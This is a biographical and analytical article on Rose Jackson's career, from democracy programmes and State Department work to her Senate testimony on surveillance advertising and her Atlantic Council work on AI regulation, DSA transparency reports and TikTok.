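# Rose Jackson's career: from the State Department to the Atlantic Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative

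## Democracy work abroad, the Senate, the State Department and a foundation, 2006–2020

Rose Jackson is an American former diplomat and company founder who has worked on democracy, human rights and, more recently, technology policy. She directed the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank in Washington, DC. The programme covers how companies and governments fund, build and govern technology. It is part of the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies online manipulation and technology's effects on human rights and democracy. Jackson no longer holds the post. The Atlantic Council's online biography, *Rose Jackson*, lists her as "Former Director", although DFRLab's undated biography, also titled *Rose Jackson*, still lists her as director.

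After college, Jackson worked on democracy programmes in Africa, then for a US senator, the State Department and a foundation, before starting a technology company. Most of the evidence for these years comes from short biographies published by her employers and hosts, and from a profile by her old college. These sources rarely contradict each other, but several share whole sentences, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The foundation work is better documented because it produced a long public report.

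### Education and field work

Jackson graduated in 2006 from Wheaton College in Massachusetts. The college's undated alumni profile, *Ambassador of change*, gives her major as international relations; the Atlantic Council adds economics. As a student she researched how sport shaped national identity in South Africa and organised a regional policy conference for students from several colleges. She then went to Kenya on a Rotary scholarship for a master's degree in international relations. She studied at the United States International University, according to *Rose Jackson*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank that made her a fellow in 2017.

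By 2010 Jackson was working for the National Democratic Institute, a Washington non-profit that supports political parties, parliaments and elections abroad. According to CNAS, she was a programme officer in Washington and Nairobi and ran programmes in Somalia and Uganda. The Atlantic Council says she advised parties, parliaments and civil-society organisations in East and Southern Africa. No biography describes the individual programmes or their results.

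In 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, she went to Libya as an adviser and political analyst for the International Organization for Migration, an intergovernmental body that assists migrants and displaced people. The Atlantic Council places her in Benghazi, where the uprising was based, and CNAS adds Tripoli, the capital. A later speaker biography, also titled *Rose Jackson*, describes her jobs in Libya and East Africa more grandly, as leading "humanitarian and political development programs". The plainer job titles in the 2017 version are probably more reliable. CNAS also credits her with important jobs on several well-known US political campaigns, without naming any of them.

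### The Senate and the State Department

Jackson next worked in Congress as a Galloway fellow, advising Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, on foreign policy and national security. The biographies do not explain who pays for the fellowship, how long it lasts or what a fellow does. *Foreign Relations*, a 2013 page from Senator Coons's office, records that he chaired the Senate's subcommittee on African affairs. Jackson had just worked in Kenya, Somalia and Uganda, experience that would have been useful there. She may have handled African questions for him, though this is only a reasonable guess.

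She moved from the Senate to the State Department as chief of staff of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL). The bureau promotes human rights, democratic government and workers' rights abroad. It also compiles the department's annual reports on human rights in other countries and gives grants to organisations working in repressive states. Tom Malinowski headed it as assistant secretary in Jackson's time. He had been Washington director of Human Rights Watch, a large independent monitoring organisation, and before that a White House and State Department speechwriter, according to *Tom Malinowski*, a profile from Georgetown University's Berkley Center.

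The exact dates of Jackson's Senate fellowship and DRL post are missing. Both almost certainly fall between 2011, when she was in Libya, and April 2016, by which time she had left the State Department.

As the bureau's chief of staff, Jackson worked for its head, Malinowski, rather than for any one programme. The only detailed account of how she did the job comes from Wheaton College and rests largely on her own description. She sat in on Malinowski's meetings with foreign officials, activists and non-profit leaders, and passed his decisions on to the bureau's 14 offices. She advised on public messaging, social media and dealings with Congress. She also planned the substance of his official trips, including which countries to visit and whom to meet there, and travelled with him. They were abroad for about half of each month, spending two or three days in each country.

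Some of the work concerned political prisoners, including a few American citizens. Jackson dealt with their families while the government tried to free the prisoners, and told the college that few things had made her prouder than meeting freed prisoners in the United States. The profile opens with a working day that covered sanctions on Burma, the protection of civilians in Iraq and Syria, the danger of genocide in Burundi, and only one issue related to technology, Chinese hacking.

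DRL has lost many of its staff and much of its role since 2025, as Maureen Meyer of the human rights group WOLA wrote after the State Department's layoffs in July 2025. By July 2026, Trump administration officials were proposing to spend some of the department's human rights money on right-wing causes in Europe and an Afrikaner group in South Africa, according to *Afrikaner and Right-Wing European Groups Would Gain From Trump’s New Human Rights Funding* (Barry-Jester and Lerner, 2026).

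### Security sector assistance at the Open Society Foundations

In April 2016 Jackson joined the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by the financier George Soros, as a senior policy adviser. She ran its Secure Partnerships Initiative, a project on how the US government could work better with foreign security forces, according to her author page on the defence news site Defense One. The foundation wanted advice ready for whoever won the presidential election that November.

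This work concerned security sector assistance rather than technology. The term refers to US money, training and equipment for foreign militaries and police, but Jackson also used it for support to the courts, ministries and civic groups that are supposed to keep armed forces in check.

The advice came out in January 2017, the month Donald Trump took office. *Untangling the Web* (Jackson, 2017) drew on seven months of research and interviews with more than 100 people. They included officials who had designed or run assistance in Washington, at embassies and at the regional military commands, as well as congressional staff, researchers and organisations that work with people on the receiving end. The report presents the interviews as general findings, without names, so readers cannot tell how many people held a given view. The spending figures come from the Security Assistance Monitor, a non-governmental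 project, because no US agency regularly compiled and published the total.

Those figures carry much of the argument.

| Security sector assistance | 2001 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All US agencies | $5.5–6 billion | just under $20 billion |
| Defense Department | just under $1 billion (about 17%) | about $11.5 billion (almost 60%) |
| State Department | $4.5 billion (over 80%) | over $8 billion (about 42%) |

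The State Department's spending nearly doubled over the period, but it lost its dominance because the Pentagon's grew more than tenfold. The large amounts of military finance that Egypt and Israel receive every year partly hide the change. Excluding those two countries, Jackson put the Pentagon's share at close to 40% in 2001 and almost 73% in 2015.

The US system of security sector assistance grew without a plan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the Defense Department one temporary fund after another to meet urgent needs, each with its own rules and managers. By Jackson's count, at least 46 offices across the government had some responsibility for this assistance, working under well over 100 separate legal authorities. President Obama had issued a directive naming the State Department as the lead agency, but the department never got the staff or procedures to lead.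 Its officials often saw a Pentagon programme only after most of the choices had been made.

Embassies had similar problems. Although an ambassador formally oversees nearly everything the US government does in a country, ambassadors approved assistance one proposal at a time and usually had nobody on staff who followed military, police and justice programmes together. Defence attachés answered both to the ambassador and to a regional military command. The Pentagon had thousands of people writing plans, mostly for whole regions, while the State Department planned country by country and tended to react to crises. The Obama directive had asked embassies for country strategies to guide everyone's work, but only one embassy had finished an annex on the security sector, and Jackson judged its goals too vague to guide any programme.

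Record-keeping was also poor. The Defense Department tracked its assistance by programme and legal authority rather than by country, so officials could not find out the full amount the United States was spending on, for example, Kenya's army. The records also did not show what the money was for. Jackson gives the example of a long-standing programme that sends foreign officers to American military schools. One officer may go because the unit at home needs better leadership, another because the US government wants a friend in that army. Both reasons are legitimate, but success would have to be judged differently in each case, and nobody had to record which reason applied. Interviewees often suspected other departments of hiding their programmes, but usually those departments lacked complete information too.

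Jackson wrote that the overall return on the more than $250 billion spent since 2001 had been poor, citing Iraq, Afghanistan, Yemen and Nigeria, yet she also argued that the government lacked the data to say with any precision what worked. The evidence for disorder is much stronger than the evidence for failure, and it does not show how much of the failure better coordination would have prevented. An army can collapse for reasons that reorganisation in Washington will not fix. Open Society Foundations' own summary, *Untangling the Web*, was a little more cautious about results and blunter about harm. It called the impact mixed and said that the aid had in some cases made corruption, human rights abuses and even terrorism worse.

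Human rights have a smaller place in the report than Jackson's previous job might suggest. She addressed it to an incoming administration of either party and argued mostly from national interest and value for taxpayers. But an annex maps the contacts between all the offices involved and shows that those responsible for democracy, governance and human rights, including DRL, are the least connected. Jackson had been chief of staff at DRL, and several of her proposals would have connected it more closely to the other offices.

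The first of them was a way to set priorities. Asking senior officials which countries are important does not work, Jackson argued, because nearly every country is important to somebody. She wanted the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, to ask instead why the United States was helping a country at all, and she offered six possible reasons:

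- to keep access to a base or transit route, as in Djibouti or Bahrain;
- to maintain a balance of power, for example against Russia or China;
- to support a partner in a conflict where the United States is involved, as in Afghanistan or Somalia;
- to build a military that can operate on its own, as in Uganda;
- to repair weak courts, abusive policing or poor governance, as in Kenya or Tunisia;
- to build one specific capability against a cross-border threat such as money laundering.

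Officials would fill in a single sheet for each region. The State Department's regional bureaus would write the first draft, and DRL and other specialist bureaus could then argue for countries it had neglected. The Pentagon would respond, and the National Security Council would settle the disputes it could. The president would then sign the result, which would last three years and be reviewed annually. The process would take no more than eight weeks. Countries on several lists would get closer joint planning. A country on no list could still receive some help, but that help should not focus on tactical training and equipment.

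The human rights concern is clearest in the second check, in which the State Department would assess the political and security risks of every listed partner over five years. It would look at corruption, public opinion of the security forces and those forces' human rights record. Where the risk of upheaval was high, agencies would cut back assistance if possible, and otherwise agree on a plan to contain the damage. But a government that needs a base badly enough will usually conclude that cutting back is not possible, and Jackson proposed no rule to prevent this.

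To run all this, the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs would become the Bureau of Political-Security Affairs and house a new coordinating hub. One office in the hub, with 10 to 20 staff, would help embassies write better strategies. The other would bring together officials on loan from DRL, other State Department bureaus, the Pentagon and USAID, the government's development agency. It would have $50 million in flexible money for work that military aid tends to leave out, such as oversight by parliaments and civic groups. Every embassy would name one person to follow the whole security sector. The Pentagon would keep its programmes but manage them through a single agency.

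The plan uses technology only for record-keeping. Jackson wanted every agency to report its spending by country each year, and the government's in-house software teams to link the separate databases to a shared dashboard. Until a proper evaluation system existed, officials would label each new programme either as transactional or symbolic, or as capacity-building, meaning an attempt to build a partner's abilities. She expected managers to call nearly everything capacity-building, but thought the labels would still be useful because they would force a conversation.

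Jackson kept nearly all of this within the president's power so that a new administration could begin at once. She accepted that full reform would require Congress to rewrite the underlying laws. Congress had already done part of that for the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017, which became law in December 2016, a month before the report appeared. Jackson welcomed the act but warned that if only the Defense Department improved, the gap between it and the State Department would widen.

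The new administration soon made that worry more pressing by proposing deep cuts to the State Department. Jackson responded in April 2017 with an opinion article in Defense One, *America's Foreign-Policy Voice Is Fracturing. Trump’s Cuts Would Make Things Worse*. She argued that the Pentagon would continue its assistance even if the State Department was cut, and that each decision about whom to train or equip would in effect set policy. The country, she warned, could end up with one foreign policy made by generals and another made by diplomats. The article condensed the report into five steps that she said would cost taxpayers little, including clear reasons for assistance, a stronger Bureau of Political-Military Affairs and spending records for each country. It calls the recent defence act the 2018 version, apparently a mistake for fiscal 2017.

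The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has also proposed putting the State Department in charge, but in a centralised system where it would manage the assistance as well as oversee it. Jackson's plan was more modest. It left the Pentagon's money and programmes where they were, which made it easier to carry out without Congress. It also meant that a small diplomatic office would have had to restrain a department with far more money and staff, and the cuts Trump proposed would have made that harder.

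### Beacon and consulting

Jackson was still at the Open Society Foundations in April 2017. Sometime later she founded a company called Beacon and became its chief executive. According to DFRLab, Beacon was a platform that used "data and marketing technology" to lower the barriers to useful civic and political involvement. The phrase suggests that Beacon tried to draw people into politics with the methods companies use to find and persuade customers, but the biographies do not explain how the product worked, who used it, who paid for it or how well it did. They also give no dates for the company and do not say whether it closed, was sold or carried on without her.

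She also worked as a consultant. *Rose Jackson*, an author biography on the law and policy site Just Security, says that she advised "mission-driven organizations and companies" on technology's impact on society. The speaker biography *Rose Jackson* says she advised on movement organising, responsible technology and building democratic institutions. Neither names a client. Just Security mentions the consulting and Beacon together, without dates, so the two may have overlapped. This evidence is thin, but it is the earliest of Jackson working on technology as a subject in its own right. Technology became her main subject in her next job, at DFRLab.

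## The Democracy + Tech Initiative and the 2021 Senate testimony

The earliest dated record of Jackson at DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's page for *Tech-enabled dis- and misinformation, social platforms, and geopolitics*, an online discussion on 3 February 2021. The page lists her as director of DFRLab's "Policy Initiative". Her undated Just Security biography gives her title as director of policy at the lab and says she consulted on technology's social effects just before that job. The consulting therefore probably ended by early 2021, though the sources give no exact starting date for either job. She became director of the Democracy + Tech Initiative when DFRLab launched it on 17 June 2021.

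### Why DFRLab added a policy programme

DFRLab had been running since 2016. Its researchers used public material, such as social media posts, to expose false stories and document human rights abuses. Investigations like these can show who ran a manipulation campaign and how it spread. The new programme focused on the advertising systems, company policies and laws that help such campaigns spread, which investigations do not change.

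DFRLab's *Atlantic Council’s Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021) gave a political reason for the move. Many governments were taking a more authoritarian approach to technology, and democracies needed a coherent one of their own. Jackson called this the greatest challenge to universal rights since the Cold War. She wanted to connect the people who worked on technology policy at home with those who worked on it abroad. Graham Brookie, DFRLab's director, said that she suited the job because she had made policy, built technology and worked with activists. The Initiative had five aims:

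- to put human rights and democracy at the centre of debates about technology;
- to look beyond the controversies of the day;
- to give people around the world a say in decisions about global technology;
- to connect groups in government, industry and civil society that worked separately;
- to promote a more diverse generation of leaders.

The Initiative began with a group of non-resident fellows that included AI experts, human rights advocates, scholars of China and former technology executives. DFRLab fellow Katherine Maher, former head of the foundation behind Wikipedia, spoke at the first event on 22 June. In December 2022 the Initiative set up a task force to plan for safer online spaces (Atlantic Council, *DFRLab Democracy + Tech Initiative launches Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web*, 2022). The task force reported the following June.

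The aims are too general to show which laws or company practices Jackson wanted to change. Her Senate testimony six months after the launch is much more specific.

### The case against the advertising model

On 9 December 2021 Jackson testified before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on communications, media and broadband. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had recently leaked internal documents about the company's effects on its users, and the head of Instagram had testified to another Commerce subcommittee the previous day. The other three witnesses at Jackson's hearing were Jessica González of the campaign group Free Press Action; Dean Eckles, a marketing professor at MIT who had worked at Facebook; and James Poulos of the conservative Claremont Institute.

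Jackson (2021), in *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson*, traced most online harms to one way of making money. She had no objection to advertising as such. Her target was advertising that depends on collecting personal data, sorting people into groups and aiming messages at each of them. The argument runs in steps:

1. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests and habits are known, so companies collect as much data as they can.
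2. People produce more data the longer they use a service, so companies try to keep them there.
3. Companies design their recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees, with that goal in mind.
4. Outrage keeps people watching and clicking, so the algorithms spread harmful material.

Citing the Aspen Institute, Jackson put the digital advertising market at about $356 billion in 2020, with nearly 29% going to Google, 25% to Facebook and 10% to Amazon. Data brokers, which buy, combine and resell personal information, formed a second market around it, and their customers could include a shoe company or a foreign intelligence agency. Websites that publish falsehoods also earned money from automated advertising, often without the advertisers knowing where their ads appeared, and could keep earning it after social media companies banned them.

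Jackson told Senator Amy Klobuchar that she had founded a small company, evidently Beacon, to help Americans take part in civic life, and had no real choice but to advertise through Facebook and Google. She said people in start-ups joked about the "startup tax", the large part of any budget that went to the biggest technology companies. The exchange appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), the printed record of the hearing.

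Eckles's evidence complicates the third and fourth steps. He explained that a large platform usually predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, then adds the predictions up:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company gives it. Hiding a post counts against it. Engagement matters a great deal in such a formula, but companies may also add predictions of whether users would call a post important or informative in a survey. Eckles also cited a leaked Facebook experiment in which a chronological feed made more money than the company's usual ranking, and caused other harms. If that result is right, Facebook was not ranking posts purely for revenue.

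Eckles saw no clear evidence that algorithmic ranking does more harm than good, partly because people react to it. Someone whose relative posts constantly about politics may see few of those posts in a ranked feed, but may unfollow the relative if every post appears. Jackson's account of the incentives is convincing, but her claim about the total effect of the algorithms was harder to prove. Eckles, who had seen these systems from the inside, was right to be more careful about it.

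### A refused loan

Jackson gave more attention to privacy than to any other harm, and she explained it with a hypothetical case adapted from an article by Martin Tisné. A fitness app records that someone has stopped exercising, while a loyalty scheme at the local bar records that the person is buying more drinks. A bank's algorithm combines the two records and labels the customer a depressed alcoholic. The bank refuses a loan, and the customer's credit score falls. In fact, the customer had lost an Apple Watch and bought a few rounds for colleagues.

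Each record is accurate about what it covers, and the error arises only when the algorithm infers the reason behind the records. The customer would find it hard to challenge an inference that nobody had disclosed.

Jackson told the senators that nothing in US law would make this illegal, which was probably too strong. González's written answers, in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, describe the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires that people be told of adverse decisions and lets them dispute inaccurate information. But the right to dispute inaccurate information gives little help to someone harmed by a false conclusion drawn from accurate data. The example supports limits on collecting and combining data better than it supports the claim that the law has a complete gap.

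Jackson named two other harms, the spread of dangerous content and the loss of the shared facts that democracy needs. Her examples included a Russian hoax about a chemical accident in Louisiana and the use of Facebook to incite genocidal violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. She treated all three harms as connected, because the data collected about people makes it easier to find those most likely to believe a message.

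### Why the United States had not acted

Jackson said one obstacle to a remedy was that responsibility for the subject was split among committees and agencies. In the Senate, Commerce dealt with privacy, Judiciary with competition, Foreign Relations with China and Homeland Security with cybersecurity, although all of them examined the same companies. Two days before she testified, a Finance subcommittee had held its own hearing on data brokers. She had made much the same complaint about scattered offices in her 2017 report on military aid, and there too had asked the White House to coordinate them.

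The other obstacle was missing information. Companies knew far more than anyone else about harm on their own services, but they could not see what happened on other platforms, and their departments did not always share what they knew. Some companies also forbade outside research in their terms of service.

Meanwhile, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had become a model for privacy laws from Brazil to Kenya. American companies followed it in Europe but generally did not offer the same protection in the United States. Jackson feared that China and Russia would gain most if democracies took different approaches to regulation, since both wanted an internet that each government could control within its borders. She called the lack of clear American rules "a foreign policy weakness and a national security threat".

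Jackson liked the Digital Services Act (DSA) best of the European proposals. It covers how online platforms moderate content, recommend it and report on both. The draft would require platforms to explain the main reasons for their recommendations and let users refuse recommendations based on personal data. It would also open company data to regulators and qualified researchers, and require some companies to assess the risks their services create. Jackson called the DSA and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act, the most significant attempt in history at comprehensive technology regulation that respects rights. She expected both to pass within a year, and they did, in 2022. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Under the final law, only the largest platforms and search engines have to offer recommendations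 that do not rely on profiling the user.

She was much less happy with several other democracies. Britain and Canada were considering laws that would make companies look for and remove vaguely defined "harmful" speech, and Australia had given an official the power to order removals. Jackson thought companies facing such laws would protect themselves by deleting too much. India threatened companies' local staff with criminal charges if their employers refused to take material down, and Russia had recently used similar threats to make Apple and Google remove an opposition app.

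These cases slightly weaken her claim about American leadership, because the democracies chose restrictive rules for their own reasons and a US privacy law might not have changed their decisions. Senator Mike Lee raised a different worry, that regulation favours big companies because they can afford lawyers. Eckles agreed that the GDPR seemed to have had this effect, but added that small companies often treated personal data worst. Jackson thought the existing patchwork of laws already favoured the largest companies.

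### The recommendations and what became of them

Jackson did not think Congress could solve the problem with one law. Regulators also needed more staff. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of technology companies, had about 1,100 full-time staff, down 37% from 1,746 in 1979, while the economy had nearly tripled. Facebook alone had almost 60,000 employees and nearly $86 billion in revenue in 2020.

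She made five main recommendations, three to Congress and two to the Biden administration. Only the last came close to being carried out.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Congress should pass a comprehensive data protection and privacy law. | A bill cleared a House committee in 2022 but never reached a floor vote, and another attempt failed in 2024. No comprehensive law appears to have passed by late 2026. A narrower 2024 law bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries. |
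| Congress should create and fund an FTC bureau for privacy, data security and other online abuses. | The House included it in the Build Back Better Act, which stalled in the Senate. The smaller law that replaced the bill in 2022 left the bureau out. The FTC opened its own Office of Technology in 2023. |
| Congress should require more transparency and accountability for online harms. | No broad transparency law appears to have passed. In 2025 Congress did require platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. |
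| The White House should name one person to lead technology policy at home and abroad. | President Biden did not create the joint post Jackson described. President Trump appointed an adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a narrower job. |
| The administration should give technology a larger place in diplomacy. | The State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. Layoffs and a reorganisation in 2025 weakened it. |

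The testimony cannot take much credit for the diplomatic bureau, because Secretary of State Antony Blinken had announced it before Jackson spoke.

Jackson's text ends with smaller proposals. She supported the Honest Ads Act, which would extend television and radio's disclosure rules for political ads to the internet, and a House bill to open advertising records to researchers. She also suggested that platforms make sharing slightly harder or have people check posts that were starting to spread very fast, and that committee staff meet informally to avoid overlapping work. Even if all this happened at once, she wrote, the digital world would "still be fraught". She wanted to give the public and government a way to set rules and seek redress, and did not expect to remove everything bad from the internet.

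Two of Jackson's former bosses were behind bills that came up at the hearing. Klobuchar announced that she and Chris Coons, whom Jackson had advised in the Senate, had introduced a bill that day to give outside researchers access to platform data. Tom Malinowski, her former boss at the State Department and by then a congressman, was a sponsor of the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act. That bill would have removed some of the platforms' legal protection when their algorithms amplified content that violated civil rights or contributed to terrorism. Jackson praised it for focusing on how platforms work rather than on content in general. Neither bill became law.

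### Transparency and fallible algorithms

Nearly everyone at the hearing wanted more transparency, but Jackson noted that few could define it. It might mean releasing unlimited data, publishing company reports or disclosing how often rules are enforced. She called transparency "a means, not an end" because each of these is useful only for a particular purpose. To explain an algorithm, for instance, a company would need to disclose what it was designed to do, how it was trained and how it affects what people see. A user who learned all this but could not change or switch off the recommendations would gain little. Without accountability, she warned, researchers could keep finding individual problems in a "bottomless pit of data" without finding the causes.

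She told Senator Richard Blumenthal that this was already distorting research. Facebook received so much attention partly because more information about it was available, she said, while YouTube and Reddit escaped scrutiny. To improve matters, DFRLab was forming a coalition with other organisations, among them the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative and the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations. The coalition would agree on common definitions and set out the trade-offs, so that laws and company policies did not each use different terms.

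The witnesses differed on what companies should disclose and to whom. Eckles suggested that companies publish the weights in their ranking formulas and more of their experiments, which would reveal their priorities without giving away all their technology. Jackson preferred to let regulators set the requirements and revise them. She would give access to sensitive data to researchers from registered non-profits who had proven expertise and published their methods and results. González wanted to admit a much wider group, including journalists, freelancers and community leaders, as long as they followed the rules. This would include more of the people who see harm first-hand, but it would also make misuse of private data harder to prevent. González thought the FTC could already act against unfair uses of data, while Jackson found its main legal power too limited.

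Jackson also warned against believing too much in algorithms. If officials think a system knows people perfectly, she told Klobuchar, they may let it set insurance premiums or criminal sentences. Eckles similarly said that the people most convinced of the companies' mastery were often their critics and the marketers selling it. When Senator Edward Markey later blamed discrimination on the "young white men" who write algorithms, Jackson agreed that people needed protection but argued that much of the discrimination came from careless design. Markey replied that it could also be deliberate, and she accepted that.

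In a written answer to Senator Raphael Warnock, Jackson advised against a single standard for all algorithms. She said agencies should first apply existing civil rights law to hiring, lending and housing, and Congress should then fill any gaps industry by industry. She later took this sectoral approach to AI.

Poulos's views differed most from those of the other witnesses. He thought the main danger was that technology companies and the security services would work together to control people's behaviour. He proposed a "Second Amendment for Compute", a legal right to own powerful computer chips and to use bitcoin. He and Jackson both feared a system like China's social credit, in which the state uses personal data to reward and punish citizens. Jackson wanted stronger regulators to prevent this, but Poulos thought they might bring it about.

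### The censorship charge

Poulos also warned the senators that some outside researchers wanted platforms to practise a kind of "predictive policing" of opinion. Republican politicians later made a more direct charge against DFRLab and similar groups over the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting in the 2020 election. DFRLab was a founding partner, according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*. Jackson had told Senator Tammy Baldwin that DFRLab had worked on the project with Stanford, the University of Washington, the platforms and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and had "decent success".

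The partnership reported some posts to the platforms. In November 2023 a Republican-led House subcommittee accused it of helping the government censor Americans, including people who had told jokes or expressed political opinions. The journalist Matt Taibbi had attacked DFRLab earlier that year, using internal Twitter documents. The partnership's researchers replied that they could not remove anything, and that the platforms applied their own rules and had taken no action on about two-thirds of the links reported to them.

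Those figures are good evidence that the platforms did not simply follow orders, but they do not fully rebut the complaint, because a federal agency was involved in an effort that led companies to remove or label some lawful speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against federal officials, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused them harm. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

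## AI, TikTok, internet governance and departure from the Atlantic Council, 2023–2026

### Two comments on AI law

In 2021 Jackson had advised the Senate to let existing agencies deal with algorithms in their own fields before Congress filled the gaps. President Biden took a similar approach in his executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. He told agencies across the government to examine how AI affected the areas they already regulated. He also ordered federal standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, and used emergency production powers to make companies share their test results.

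Jackson commented the same day in the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?*, which collected reactions from 11 of the council's experts. She called the order "more than just posturing" and saw it as a major step towards a sectoral approach to AI, because every agency had to look at AI within its own jurisdiction. Under a sectoral approach, for instance, a financial regulator would handle AI in lending and a health regulator AI in medicine. Jackson also pointed to the order's call for Congress to legislate, and thought the hard conversations about AI were still to come.

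Several of her colleagues were less impressed. Lloyd Whitman, who ran the council's GeoTech Center, warned that much of the order depended on new rules, which would take time and face court challenges, and which a later president could reverse. Frances Burwell said the EU's planned AI Act would carry large fines, while Biden was relying mainly on the government's influence as a customer. Carole House doubted that the agencies would get enough money for all the work the order gave them.

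Steven Tiell called the order "the equivalent of vaporware", software that a company announces but never delivers. Tiell also thought Biden had abandoned the rights-based approach of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of White House principles from 2022, by leaving out consent, explanation and redress. Jackson had presented the Blueprint as one of the foundations of the order. This objection matters for her position because her own work favoured rights-based tech governance, which starts from the human rights people already hold offline. An agency can apply an old discrimination law to an algorithm without giving the person affected any new right to an explanation or an appeal.

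Whitman's warning proved accurate. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The sectoral approach survived because agencies kept their existing laws, but they were no longer under Biden's instruction to apply them to AI. Other governments were also turning towards lighter rules. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, surveyed people in six countries and found that they did not favour deregulation.

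Jackson was more cautious about the AI Act, on which EU negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. In the Atlantic Council's *The EU made a deal on AI rules*, she pointed out that nobody outside the talks had seen the final text and advised readers to distrust confident verdicts. She expected the Act to take two years to come into force, but it did so in August 2024, with its provisions applying in stages. Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Democracy + Tech Initiative, was more willing to criticise the deal. He objected to exemptions that could let police use emotion recognition, which the negotiators had agreed to ban in workplaces and schools.

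Jackson thought the DSA and the Digital Markets Act deserved more attention for the time being. They already covered some uses of AI, such as the algorithms that recommend posts and products, and they would set a standard for what technology companies had to disclose. She added that the United States still needed a comprehensive privacy law before it could engage seriously with this kind of regulation. Jackson does not appear to have published anything longer on AI regulation.

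### Moderators and their languages

The DSA required the largest platforms and search engines to report how many people moderated content in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first reports were due on 6 November 2023, and soon afterwards Komaitis, Jacqueline Malaret and Jackson compared the figures from six companies in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). A moderator who does not know a language can still spot nudity or spam, but will probably miss a threat that depends on slang or local politics.

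| Company | Official EU languages covered in its report | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24 | The company warned against adding up the numbers. |
| Meta | 24 | Moderators outside the EU also handle some of these languages. |
| TikTok | 24 | Only one or two people covered Irish or Maltese. |
| Snapchat | 12 | It listed "language support" without mentioning moderation. |
| X | 11 | It counted its worldwide staff, all 2,294 of them as English speakers. |
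| LinkedIn | 11 | It left out English. |

English-speaking moderators were the largest group, followed by German and French speakers. X and LinkedIn reported no Danish-speaking moderators. Staffing was not always proportional to the number of users. Meta had more users in Italy than in Germany, but it had disproportionately many German-speaking moderators, even after accounting for users in Austria.

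The three researchers said that X had "clearly sidestepped" the rules. They treated LinkedIn differently because it seemed to have reported honestly, which revealed how little it covered. If regulators punish honest reporting more than evasion, other companies will learn to disclose less. The researchers left open how the European Commission should deal with this.

The moderator counts cannot be used to rank the companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare*, YouTube counted anyone who had reviewed at least ten videos in a language during the first half of 2023, which does not measure how many people it employed to do that work. The gaps in language coverage are more informative than the totals. A later academic study, reported in The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation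 bring brand safety concerns*, used the same kind of data to estimate how many people those gaps affected. It found that 16 million EU users of X (14% of the total) and 8 million EU users of LinkedIn (16%) had no moderators for their national language.

Moderation is part of a field that companies call trust and safety, which covers the policies, tools and staff that protect people online. The Initiative's task force on safer online spaces, which included more than 40 experts, had studied this field earlier in 2023 and published its findings in June as the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023). Kat Duffy directed the work. Jackson was one of eight people on the steering committee, which advised on the project and reviewed drafts before the other members saw them, according to the project's page, the Atlantic Council's *Scaling trust on the web* (2023). She also spoke at the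 launch and discussed the findings in August on a Lawfare podcast, *Can We Build a Trustworthy Future Web?* (2023). The report as a whole is not a statement of her views.

The task force started from the idea that whatever happens offline will also happen online. No design will remove racism or struggles for power, and a democracy has to accept some harm to preserve freedom. But product design and business models can make harm worse, particularly for groups that already suffer most of it. The experts thought that companies had too little incentive to prevent this and that governments had historically been too slow, except in censoring or spying on people. They therefore addressed most of their recommendations to charitable funders, asking them to pay for research and shared safety tools and to help turn trust and safety into an independent profession. Jackson's Senate testimony had relied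 much more on legislation. The two approaches are compatible, but a foundation, unlike the DSA, cannot force a platform to open its data.

### The case against singling out TikTok

Jackson's longest publication from these years, DFRLab's *TikTok*, came out in February 2024. She wrote it with Seth Stodder, a former Homeland Security official, and Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at DFRLab. TikTok, a short-video app, had about 150 million users in the United States, and many politicians wanted to ban it or force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it. The three held roundtables with specialists in security, law, China and technology. They asked how TikTok differed from other platforms, and whether the Chinese government could get the same results without it.

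The researchers thought TikTok clearly differed from other platforms only in being subject to Chinese control. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services, and those who refuse can face detention or prosecution. The law also covers intelligence work abroad. ByteDance could therefore hardly refuse a demand for American data or for help with propaganda. The researchers found no public evidence that China was systematically using TikTok for either purpose, but little would have stopped it from doing so.

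They were less alarmed by the amount of data TikTok collected. One security company had found that TikTok gathered more than almost any rival, but Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, judged its practices normal for the industry. Meta collected nearly the same kinds of information. China had also stolen millions of American records by hacking and could legally buy more from data brokers. One broker, Acxiom, claimed to have up to 11,000 pieces of information on each of 2.5 billion people.

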